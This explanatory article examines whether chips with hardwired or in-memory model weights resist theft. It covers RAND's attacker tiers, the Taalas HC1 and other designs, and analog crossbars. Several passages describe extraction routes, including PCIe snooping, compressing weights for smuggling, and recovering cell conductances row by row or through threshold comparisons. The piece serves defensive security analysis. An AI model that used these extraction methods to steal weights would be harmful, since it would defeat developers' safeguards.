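# Model weights built into chips: do hardwired and in-memory designs protect them from theft?

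## Why weights are exposed when a model runs

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, and knows or can work out how they are arranged in the model, can run it on other hardware without usage limits or monitoring by its developer.

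To guard against theft, developers usually encrypt model weights on disk and decrypt them only inside the machines that serve the model. Some newer inference chips have one model's weights built into their wiring at manufacture, and others hold the weights inside the memory arrays that do the arithmetic. Neither kind has to load the weights from an outside file each time the model runs. This raises the possibility of sealed inference, in which hardware returns a model's outputs but provides no way to extract its weights. How much protection this would add to encryption depends on where weights are currently exposed, and to whom.

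Model weights are tempting to steal because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. It puts the cost of running a model, once somebody has the weights, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights of Meta's LLaMA, among the most capable models of its time, leaked and spread online in 2023.

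### Eight billion weights in four gigabytes

A language model with 8 billion weights is small. The largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. An 8-billion-weight model generates text one token at a time. For each token, it turns the text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by grids of weights, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. This uses nearly all of the model's weights each time.

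At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, this model fills 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the model shrinks to 4 gigabytes (slightly more in practice, because the scaling factors shared by groups of weights must also be stored). Developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*).

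A thief can compress a model further than a developer would, because a stolen copy does not have to run efficiently straight away. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on another billion tokens to repair the damage. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. At that rate the 8-billion-parameter model would take up 1.15 gigabytes. This extrapolation is loose, because their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model went no lower than about 1.5 bits per weight. Still, a thief probably needs to copy much less data than the server holds.

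Inference also needs a second store of data. To choose the next token, the model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the server keeps them in a cache. If a model has 32 layers, and each layer keeps a key and a value of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits, the cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token and passes a gigabyte after 8,000 tokens. This cache differs for every conversation and changes with every token, so it needs writable memory. The weights change only when someone updates the model, so a designer can consider making them permanent.

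### One weight's path through a server

One of the 8 billion weights has the value −3, encoded in four bits, and starts in an encrypted file. When the service starts up, the serving program identifies itself to a key management system, a separate service that controls access to decryption keys, and receives the key. The server's main processor then decrypts the file, which leaves the −3 unencrypted in main memory. The server copies it across an internal link, usually PCIe, to the accelerator, the chip (most often a graphics processor, or GPU) that does most of the arithmetic. The copy is stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator.

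It stays there as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this memory as effectively a read-only store of the model, which the accelerator rereads on every pass. For each new token, the −3 travels from that memory through small buffers on the processor to an arithmetic unit, which multiplies it by an input.

A chip normally has to decrypt weights before computing with them, because multiplying by a weight of −3 requires the value −3. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted numbers, would avoid this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

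An attacker who taps the path after decryption gets usable data. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone. Serving software makes such attacks easier because it stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker can infer where each layer begins from the raw bytes alone. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout, with the aim of "cost imposition, not secrecy".

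Confidential computing partly protects weights while a model runs. The hardware isolates a program in a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory, so that even the host machine's operating system cannot read it. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation, and the model's owner can withhold the decryption key until that signature has been verified. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes delivering the key after attestation, then decrypting the weights inside the protected memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also wants decryption tied cryptographically to attestation, but warns that confidential computing does not secure a whole system by itself. Intel and AMD, for instance, do not promise that their versions stop sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Narrowing the Gap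 between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

Accounts conflict on whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements over the earlier Hopper generation, though no cloud provider then offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode for testing. Jain and colleagues, writing later, say that both generations only control who may read the memory and leave the weights there in plaintext, because encryption would slow down every access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links and counts weights in GPU memory as protected, which is consistent with either account. There is less doubt about exposure inside the processor. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that data may sit in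 plaintext in on-processor memory even in LITE, a research design that keeps GPU memory encrypted.

| Where the weight is | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | Enciphered | Enciphered |
| Main memory | In the clear | Enciphered |
| Link to the accelerator | In the clear | Enciphered |
| Accelerator memory | In the clear | Closed to other software; accounts of encryption conflict |
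| Buffers and arithmetic unit on the processor | In the clear | In the clear, behind the chip's isolation |

### Using a secret without releasing it

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with secret keys and solved it in hardware. A hardware security module stores a key and performs operations with it internally. When a server needs a digital signature, it sends the module the data to sign, and the module returns the signature. The key is non-exportable, meaning that no command returns it. An attacker who takes over the server can request signatures until the break-in ends, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

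RAND proposed storing the weights themselves, not only their decryption key, inside a protected device that supports inference and limited fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model) but has no means of outputting the weights. Hardware would enforce these limits, and a tamperproof enclosure would surround the device. RAND considered this far more robust than the other approaches it examined, partly because no employee or group of employees could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. In 2024 it knew of no implementation. It did not resolve how the devices would transfer weights to one another when a service has to grow, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from many of the model's answers.

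Weights are harder to confine than encryption keys because they take up far more space. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes and fits in a corner of one small chip. The 4-gigabyte model is 125 million times larger, far more than a GPU can hold on its processor die, so the weights are stored in neighbouring memory chips and sent to the processor continually. To generate 100 tokens a second for one user, the accelerator must read 800 billion weights, or 400 gigabytes, every second. Mike Borza, a security technologist at the chip-design company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers judge AI systems by this memory traffic, and that encryption delays of even a few clock cycles add up over so many accesses. Building the weights into the processor would remove the traffic and, with it, one of the places where an attacker could eavesdrop.

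A thief can also use an imperfect copy of a model's weights, whereas a few wrong bits make a cryptographic key useless. Quantization shows that a model still works when every weight is slightly wrong. RAND warns that, for some models, even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities.

A model's size does help the defender in one respect, because larger models take longer to smuggle out. RAND gives the example of a server whose output cannot exceed 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Stealing the 4-gigabyte model would take less than 14 months, or about four months if the thief could first compress it to 1.15 gigabytes. RAND concedes that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

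### Who might steal them

Attackers differ in what they can reach. A remote intruder breaks into a server over the network and can run software there, but has no physical access to the hardware. Brown and colleagues assume a remote intruder who has found unencrypted weights on the server and must hide them in the server's normal traffic to get them out. An insider already has legitimate access to files, systems or buildings.

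Someone who steals or buys a chip can examine it unobserved for as long as they like. This is a minor risk for ordinary accelerators, because their memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but it is more serious for chips that store their weights permanently. The manufacturer and its subcontractors see the design before any chip is made, including the weights if the design contains them. A state can combine all these kinds of access by recruiting an employee, intercepting a shipment and sending the chip to a government laboratory.

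RAND sorts attackers by resources instead, into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), each including the abilities of those below it. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to one category, so a system at SL3, for example, can probably thwart an OC3 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), repeats the figures for people and money.

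| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Some measures for weights that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Stronger encryption; keys in a management system; weights on servers only |
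| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Few central copies; interfaces that hinder copying |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network, or devices modelled on hardware security modules |

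RAND describes the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it thought SL5 was out of reach. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper two. The budgets also need careful reading, because a state that already has the laboratory and staff pays far less for one more operation than it would to build the capability from scratch. An attack that looks too expensive for a single model may therefore be affordable.

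Attackers in the same category of one classification can fall into different categories of the other. The person with a chip on a bench may be a hobbyist with $1,000 or an intelligence agency, and what they can learn from the chip depends on their resources.

### Layers and photomasks

What someone can find in a chip depends on how manufacturers build it. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, are in the silicon at the bottom. Above them are layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation and joined by small vertical connections. The factory makes these layers one at a time. For each layer, it coats the surface with a light-sensitive film and shines light through a photomask, a stencil for that layer. The resulting pattern determines where material stays and where it is removed. An advanced chip requires dozens of masks.

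All chips made from one set of masks carry the same pattern. If the presence or absence of a connection encodes a bit of a weight, every copy of the chip holds that bit, with or without power, until someone destroys the chip. Replacing the model requires a re-spin, which means making new masks for the layers that hold the weights and manufacturing new chips.

### The case for built-in weights

The argument that such chips protect a model has five premises. Four concern theft, and the fifth concerns whether the chip would be worth having. If any of the four about theft is false, some attacker can steal the model. This follows from RAND's general point that investing in security against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

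1. The chip has no export path, meaning no command, test port or data link through which the stored weights could leave.
2. Nobody can read the weights by opening, imaging or probing the chip at a cost they would tolerate.
3. Running the model does not leak the weights, whether through power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or the answers themselves.
4. No copy that is easier to steal exists elsewhere, for example in the developer's own files or at the factory.
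5. A model that nobody can change after manufacture is still worth deploying.

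## How a model is fixed in a chip's wiring

A chip has hardwired weights when its manufacturer builds the value of each weight into the chip's circuits or wiring, so that nobody can change it afterwards. An ordinary server has to load its weights after it powers on, while a hardwired chip's weights are already in its metal.

Some chips that sound similar do not meet this definition. Sohu, a chip from the company Etched, fixes the sequence of operations in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Sohu does not fix the weights. Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM, a fast memory that sits on the processor and loses its contents without power. Cerebras fits 40 gigabytes of SRAM on one wafer-sized chip. Keeping the weights in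 SRAM removes the constant traffic between the processor and separate memory chips, but somebody still has to decrypt a file of weights and send it to the chip whenever the service starts. A thief could therefore try to steal the weights used by any of these chips much as they would with a GPU.

Most designers of hardwired chips want speed and lower power consumption, not secrecy. Liu and colleagues note that even reading a weight from SRAM typically takes several times as much energy as the arithmetic that uses it. Building the weight into the arithmetic circuit eliminates that read. The difficulty is fitting billions of weights onto a chip, and the three designs below differ mainly in how they try to do this.

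### Multiplying by a constant

A GPU's multiplier has to work for any two numbers. If the designer knows one of them in advance, such as a model's weight, a smaller circuit will do. Moving a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so a circuit can turn an input x into 2x, 4x or 8x without any logic gates, by connecting the wires one, two or three places over. To multiply x by a weight of 7, the circuit can compute 8x − x, which takes one subtraction. Adding 4x, 2x and x would give the same result but take two adders. A weight of −3 also takes one subtraction, because −3x = x − 4x.

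In general, the designer writes each weight w as a short sum of positive and negative powers of two:

$$w x = \sum_i c_i \, 2^{s_i} x, \qquad c_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Each s is a number of places to shift, and fewer terms mean fewer adders. The finished circuit multiplies by 7 using the shift and the subtraction, and has no memory cell containing the number 7.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes building a whole language model this way. Every layer is laid out on the chip, and the inputs flow from one layer to the next. A weight of zero needs no circuit, so Li rounds very small weights to zero, which removes 15 to 25% of the multipliers in a typical quantized model. Li presents the design partly as a defence against theft, and estimates that copying the weights out of the chip would cost more than $50,000.

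Nobody has made this chip, so Li's evidence comes from simulation and from tests on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. In the simulation, a constant multiplier and the circuit that accumulates its results take 243 gates, against 1,180 for a general 8-bit version. The real advantage is probably smaller, because Li elsewhere puts a general 8-bit multiplier at 200 to 300 gates, and the shift-and-add part of the constant one accounts for 156 of its 243. The saving was also smaller in the FPGA test, at 45%. Sixty-four constant multipliers feeding one output used 788 of the FPGA's basic logic blocks, against 1,425 for 64 general ones.

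Li also tried a complete small network with 64 inputs, 128 intermediate values, 64 outputs and 16,384 weights. A conventional version used 21% of the FPGA's logic blocks. Despite the 45% saving, the hardwired version needed 321% and did not fit. A general multiplier takes about 22 blocks, so the conventional version cannot have had one for every weight and must have reused the same multipliers with different weights. A constant multiplier is smaller but multiplies by only one fixed number, so the chip needs a separate one for every nonzero weight in the model.

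At 243 gates per weight, TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, would need about 267 billion gates, or roughly a trillion transistors. Li projects that the model would fit on a 520-square-millimetre chip made in an older 28-nanometre process, but this projection does not follow from the multiplier design, because it gives each weight only the area of four bits of read-only memory. The bits alone would take up 528 square millimetres, and routing and control circuits would bring the total to 850. Li then reduces the total to 520, citing "optimized synthesis".

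Liu and colleagues give a more pessimistic estimate for constant multipliers. At 200 or more transistors per weight, GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, would cover 176,000 square millimetres, or about four whole wafers, even in a much denser 5-nanometre process. Because each region would carry different weights, it would need its own set of photomasks. The more than 200 sets would cost $6 billion. At the same area per weight, even the 1.1-billion-weight model would take about 1,600 square millimetres, roughly twice the size of the largest single chips.

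### Sorting inputs by weight

Liu and colleagues' method, Metal-Embedding, avoids the need for a multiplier for every weight. Quantization limits a 4-bit weight to 16 values. In GPT-oss 120B, one output of a layer typically combines 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, so many of the inputs must share a weight value. Metal-Embedding adds up all the inputs that share a value, then multiplies the total once.

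Take four inputs, 5, 2, 7 and 1, with weights 3, −2, 3 and −2. The ordinary method multiplies four times and adds the results:

$$3 \cdot 5 + (-2) \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 7 + (-2) \cdot 1 = 30$$

A Metal-Embedding circuit has one region for the weight 3 and another for −2. Wires carry the inputs 5 and 7 to the region for 3, and the inputs 2 and 1 to the region for −2. Each region adds what it receives and multiplies the sum by its weight:

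$$3 \cdot (5 + 7) + (-2) \cdot (2 + 1) = 36 - 6 = 30$$

The result is the same with two multiplications instead of four. For 2,880 inputs and 16 weight values, the circuit needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

Sending each input one bit at a time, starting with the ones place, also simplifies the addition. At each step, a region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1. In binary, the four inputs are 101, 010, 111 and 001.

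| Value of the current bit | 1s in the region for 3 | 1s in the region for −2 | Weighted count | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3·2 − 2·1 = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3·1 − 2·1 = 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3·2 − 2·0 = 6 | 24 |
| | | | **Total** | **30** |

To change the second weight from −2 to 3, a designer would move one wire from the −2 region to the 3 region and leave the counters, multipliers and adders the same. The routing of the wires therefore encodes the entire model, and anyone who could trace each wire from its input to its region would know the weights.

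All the chips can use the same underlying circuit design because it does not depend on the weights. Liu and colleagues give each output 106 counters with 32 inputs each. Ninety counters would be enough for 2,880 inputs if the inputs for each weight value exactly filled their counters. The other 16 allow for one partly filled counter per value, so the same design works for any set of weights. The wires that encode the model run through metal layers 8 to 11, above the transistors, where features are coarse enough to print with older, cheaper equipment. The chips share photomasks for all other layers, including the finest, which need the most expensive masks. For the 16 chips that hold GPT-oss 120B, Liu and colleagues estimate that sharing reduces the cost of photomasks from $480 million to $65 million.

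Metal-Embedding also takes much less space than constant multipliers. Liu and colleagues laid out a grid of 1,024 by 128 weights with each method and compared the area with that of an SRAM just large enough to store the same weights. Constant multipliers took 14.3 times as much space as the SRAM, while Metal-Embedding took 0.95 times as much, including the circuits for doing the arithmetic.

The complete design, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU (language processing unit), is a layout study. Liu and colleagues wrote the main circuits in a hardware description language, then used commercial tools to place and wire them for a 5-nanometre process. The embedded wiring fitted in its four layers without congestion, and the design passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks. This is good evidence that the wiring is feasible, but it cannot show what share of manufactured chips would work. The links between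 chips exist only in simulation.

Each of the 16 chips would measure 827 square millimetres, and the whole system would draw 6.9 kilowatts. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would generate 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the 45 tokens a second measured on an Nvidia H100 GPU. This ratio is not very informative, because their system would divide its output among up to 216 simultaneous conversations, at about 1,160 tokens a second each, while 45 tokens a second is very low for a GPU that can also serve many users at once.

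Because the model is split among chips, someone who stole a single chip would have roughly a sixteenth of it. Each layer of GPT-oss 120B contains 128 blocks of weights called "experts", only four of which are active for any one token. Each chip holds eight experts per layer and a slice of the remaining weights.

### A transistor for each weight

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, has a working chip called the HC1. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, announced the chip in *The path to ubiquitous AI* in February 2026, along with a public chatbot and a developer interface. The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

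Taalas stores the weights in mask ROM, a type of read-only memory that manufacturers have long used for start-up programs and other fixed data. In a conventional mask ROM, a grid of wires crosses an array of transistors, and each transistor represents one bit. Tekmos' *The Design of a Masked ROM*, a chip maker's account of its own product, explains how the chip reads a bit. The chip activates a row wire, which switches on the transistor. If a metal contact joins the transistor to the column wire, the column's voltage drops to zero and the chip reads a 0. If the contact is missing, the voltage stays up and the chip reads a 1. A photomask determines which contacts exist. Nobody can modify them once the part is built, according to MSOE's *ROM* (2021), a set of engineering course slides.

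An ordinary mask ROM still has to send its bits to a separate multiplier, but Taalas says it has combined the two. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Bajic claims that one transistor can store four bits and also "do the multiply related to it", using a "fully digital" method. He called it a clever trick and declined to explain it. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, described a "mask ROM recall fabric" for the model and an SRAM fabric for data that changes.

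Taalas's patent filing *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding* suggests how this might work. It describes multiplier circuits that produce a set of results, memory cells that store addresses corresponding to weight values, and a selection circuit that uses an address to pick a result. If the input is 5 and weights have four bits, a shared group of multipliers could multiply 5 by each of the 16 possible weight values. For each weight that applies to this input, the selection circuit would then pick one of the 16 products, such as −15 for a weight of −3. Since a layer may apply thousands of weights to each input, sharing 16 multiplications would save a great deal of circuitry.

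A second filing, *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections*, covers a dense mask ROM in which neighbouring transistors share connections and small vertical links between layers determine the stored data. If such a link can join a transistor to any one of 16 wires, the choice of wire stores four bits. If those wires carry the 16 products, switching on the transistor both reads the weight and delivers the product. Together the filings would explain Bajic's claim, but this explanation is inferred from them, and Taalas has not confirmed that the HC1 works this way.

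The HC1's published specifications support the general idea. The chip has 53 billion transistors and 8 billion weights, which is fewer than seven transistors per weight, even counting the transistors that do other work. Liu and colleagues put the average constant multiplier for 4-bit weights at 42.5 transistors, before counting the circuits that add up the results. Eight billion of those would take 340 billion transistors, so the HC1's weights must share multipliers. The weights also cannot be stored in ordinary SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit and would need 144 billion transistors even at three bits per weight.

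The chip's speed also makes it unlikely that the weights come from outside. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user in its own benchmarks, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 in a test of the public chatbot. The article lists about 230 for Nvidia's H200 with the same model, and 1,936 for Cerebras. To generate 16,000 tokens a second, a conventional accelerator that rereads 3 gigabytes of weights for each token would need to move 48 terabytes a second, 14 times what an H100's memory can deliver. The HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory.

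TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes the HC1 in a 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece, and its card uses about 200 watts. To fit the model, Taalas compressed it to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPU versions. It is unclear how these formats relate to the four bits per transistor that Bajic described to The Next Platform.

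Only two metal layers change from one model to another. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 layers. As with Metal-Embedding, the great majority of the chip is the same whatever model it runs. Anyone trying to recover the weights could concentrate on the two layers that differ.

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model wired into the HC1, and GPT-oss 120B and TinyLlama are also freely available. Thieves have therefore had no reason to steal these models' weights from a chip, so the HC1 does not yet provide evidence of how well hardwiring protects secret weights.

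### The second generation and AMD's purchase

Taalas aims to fit about 20 billion weights, in a standard 4-bit format, on each chip of its second-generation platform, the HC2. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. They could work in sequence, each running some of the layers and passing its results to the next. The Next Platform reports that the ordinary PCIe links in a server would be fast enough, since only these intermediate results have to travel between the cards.

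In February, Bajic said a mid-sized reasoning model, still on the HC1 platform, was due in the company's laboratories in the spring. A frontier model on the HC2 would follow, with deployment planned for the winter. Compared with the HC1, this would be a much harder test of the manufacturing method and of developers' willingness to hand over valuable weights to be built into a chip.

AMD (2026), the maker of Instinct GPUs, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on conditions being met.

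AMD intends to add Taalas's technology to its plans for future accelerators and to develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. In its August announcement, AMD gave no date for the HC2 and did not explain how the combined systems would split work between GPUs and hardwired chips. The split matters for security because the weights for any part of a model run on a GPU would have to be loaded and decrypted in the usual way.

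### What stays outside the wiring

None of the three designs hardwires everything a model uses. The cache of keys and values has to stay in writable memory. Some designs also don't hardwire the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token at the start of the calculation. The model looks up one row of this table at a time and does not multiply by it, so hardwiring it would bring little benefit.

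| | Immutable Tensor Architecture | Hardwired-Neurons LPU | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Simulation and small FPGA tests | Chip layout | Working chip |
| Embedding table | Host computer | External memory beside each chip | Not disclosed |
| Keys and values | Host computer | SRAM on the chip, then external memory | SRAM on the chip |
| Adapters | None in the basic design | Proposed for later | SRAM on the chip |

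The embedding table is a small part of most models. In Llama-2-7B, it holds 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, which makes 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. A thief who copied only this table would be far from having a working model.

Li's design leaves the most outside the chip. The host computer stores the embedding table and the cache, carries out the attention step (in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones) and chooses each new token. The hardwired chip therefore has to send intermediate results to the host for every layer. Li counts 832 kilobytes of traffic per token, excluding the queries, which are intermediate results the host also needs for attention. Whoever controls the host can see these intermediate results as well as the model's final answers. Li also suggests a hybrid that keeps 30 to 40% of the weights in SRAM so that developers can update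 them. The chip would have to load those weights from a file, as a conventional chip does.

The HC1 keeps more on the chip, but it has limited room. If each weight takes one transistor, about 45 billion transistors remain. Even if all of them were used for SRAM, they would store less than a gigabyte, enough for the keys and values of about 7,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. Storing the keys and values in fewer bits would make room for more tokens. Users can set how much text the chip handles at once.

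The HC1 also accepts adapters, small sets of changeable weights that adjust a fixed model. It uses a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original grid of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids, A and B:

$$y = W x + B(Ax)$$

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter might use a matrix A with 16 rows and a matrix B with 16 columns, which together contain 131,072 weights. That is less than 1% as many, so A and B can fit in SRAM while W stays in the wiring.

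An adapter has to be loaded onto the chip from outside, so it needs the same protection in storage and in transit as any other weight file. For some customers, it may be the only part worth stealing. If a company fine-tunes Llama on its private records and runs the result on an HC1, the model in the wiring is already public, and only the adapter contains anything the company wants to keep secret.

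## How in-memory compute chips hold weights

A hardwired chip can run only the model in its photomasks. An in-memory compute chip also does its arithmetic where the weights are, but it stores them in memory cells that can be written after the chip leaves the factory, so the manufacturer never needs access to the weights. However, a circuit that can set an analog cell accurately must also be able to measure it, and whoever controls the measurement can learn the weight.

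### Arithmetic with currents

The usual structure is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell wherever a row crosses a column. Each cell lets current through more or less easily. This property, its conductance, stands for a weight, and the voltage on each row stands for an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a junction equal those flowing out, so the currents from all the cells on a column add up in the column wire. If row i has voltage V and the cell where it meets column j has conductance G, the column carries

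$$I_j = \sum_i V_i \, G_{ij}$$

With two rows, at 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and two columns, the sums work out as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS gives 1 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS gives 6 µA | 5 µS gives 1 µA |
| **Column current** | **7 µA** | **3 µA** |

Converters at the ends of the columns turn the currents into numbers. All the columns produce their results at once, and no weight has to move.

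A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. For a weight of −3, the "plus" cell conducts almost nothing and the "minus" cell conducts three units. A prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron, described in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), uses four flash memory cells per weight so that the inputs can be negative too.

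The same arithmetic can reveal the weights. If someone applies 0.1 volts to the first row and nothing to the second, the columns carry 1 and 2 microamperes. Dividing by 0.1 volts gives the first row's conductances, 10 and 20 microsiemens. Repeating the measurement with the voltage on the second row gives the other two. Anyone who can choose an array's inputs and see its raw outputs can therefore recover all its conductances with one measurement per row, without using a command to read memory.

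Real converters make this harder. Their range has to cover the current of a whole column, so a single cell may change the result by less than one step. An attacker could try to overcome this limit by applying many input patterns and solving for the conductances that best fit all the results. Rahman and Burleson (2025) likewise warn in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* that an attacker can infer weights through the circuits around a crossbar without direct access to its cells. An ordinary user cannot do this, because they only send and receive text, with many layers of the model in between. A sealed chip has to limit everyone else to the same access.

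### Four kinds of cell

The crossbar above is analog because its currents can take any value within a range. Digital in-memory compute places small logic circuits among cells that store ordinary bits, so its results are exact. Some designs combine the two. EnCharge AI's chips, for example, store weights as bits in SRAM and add up the products as electric charge on capacitors. Someone who reads the bits out of such a chip gets the exact weights, even though the chip adds in analog.

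Flash memory holds a weight as charge trapped in an insulating layer, which changes how well a transistor conducts. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a disordered state, which conducts poorly, and a crystalline state, which conducts well. In resistive memory, whose cells are often called memristors, a voltage grows or shrinks a thin conducting filament. SRAM holds each bit in a small loop of transistors.

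| Cell | Weight survives power-off? | Typical number of rewrites | Precision of a stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Yes | Thousands to about 100,000 | 3 to 6 bits |
| Phase-change | Yes, but it drifts | Millions or more | About 4 bits |
| Resistive | Yes, but it drifts | From about 100,000 to many millions, depending on the material | About 4 bits; up to 6 in laboratory tests |
| SRAM | No | Practically unlimited | Exact |

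The precision figures depend on what researchers measure. Narayanan and colleagues set their flash cells to 16 levels, nominally 4 bits, and found that whole multiplications had errors equivalent to those of 3- to 4-bit weights. Park, Koo and colleagues measured more than 6 bits in a single flash cell (*Model-Inversion-Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, 2026). The 4-bit figure for phase-change and resistive cells, one day after programming, comes from simulations by Karfakis and Gupta (*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, 2026).

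Wear is rarely a problem for inference. A flash chip that survives 10,000 rewrites could take a new model every day for 27 years. Developers may also leave the array unchanged and update only an adapter, as *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) proposes.

Chip area is a tighter limit. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that their design holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, so an 8-billion-weight model would need about 1,700 square millimetres, twice the area of Taalas's HC1. The flash cells occupy about a twentieth of that area, and the circuits that drive and measure them take up most of the rest. The same model would need about 120,000 square millimetres at the density of the phase-change chip in their comparison. It would need about 58,000, most of a standard wafer, with a recent digital SRAM design at 8 bits per weight.

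An SRAM chip of ordinary size therefore cannot hold such a model all at once. Karfakis and Gupta explain that SRAM designs tend to load one block of weights, use it and replace it with the next. These designs, like the Groq and Cerebras chips, still need someone to decrypt a file of weights and send it to them. Only the other three kinds of cell can keep a model on the chip from one day to the next, so the model is still there if someone steals the chip.

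### Setting a cell by reading it back

The same electrical pulse can change different cells by different amounts, so to set a weight accurately, a chip writes a little, reads the cell and writes again. Suppose the target conductance is 30 microsiemens and the tolerance is 1. If the cell measures 22 after one pulse, 27 after a second and 29.5 after a third, the chip stops. The remaining error of 0.5 microsiemens is called programming noise, and it stays in the cell until the next write. *Hierarchical Multi-Mode Computing in Interlayer-Coupled 3D RRAM Crossbar Arrays* reports using this method to set resistive cells to 6-bit precision.

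An array programmable this way contains a circuit for reading individual cells. Sealing the chip means either disabling that circuit after programming, for instance by blowing a fuse, or restricting it to authorised users. Keeping the measured value on the chip and reporting only whether a cell matches its target is not enough. If each cell has 16 possible levels, an attacker who can choose the comparison threshold can find a cell's level with four yes-or-no answers.

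Disabling the read circuit still leaves the converters, which the chip needs for inference. The IBM and Micron prototype has both routes to the weights. Its builders program the flash through the memory wafer, then run multiplications through a separate logic chip bonded to that wafer. The logic chip stores the converted results in a buffer, which test equipment reads. This is reasonable for a laboratory prototype, but a commercial chip with the same test connection would let an attacker use the one-row-at-a-time method.

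The conductance of phase-change cells drifts downward over time, which makes it harder to disable measurement permanently. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports that, in tests of the language model ALBERT on an IBM chip, drift reduced accuracy by roughly 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut the loss to less than 1%.

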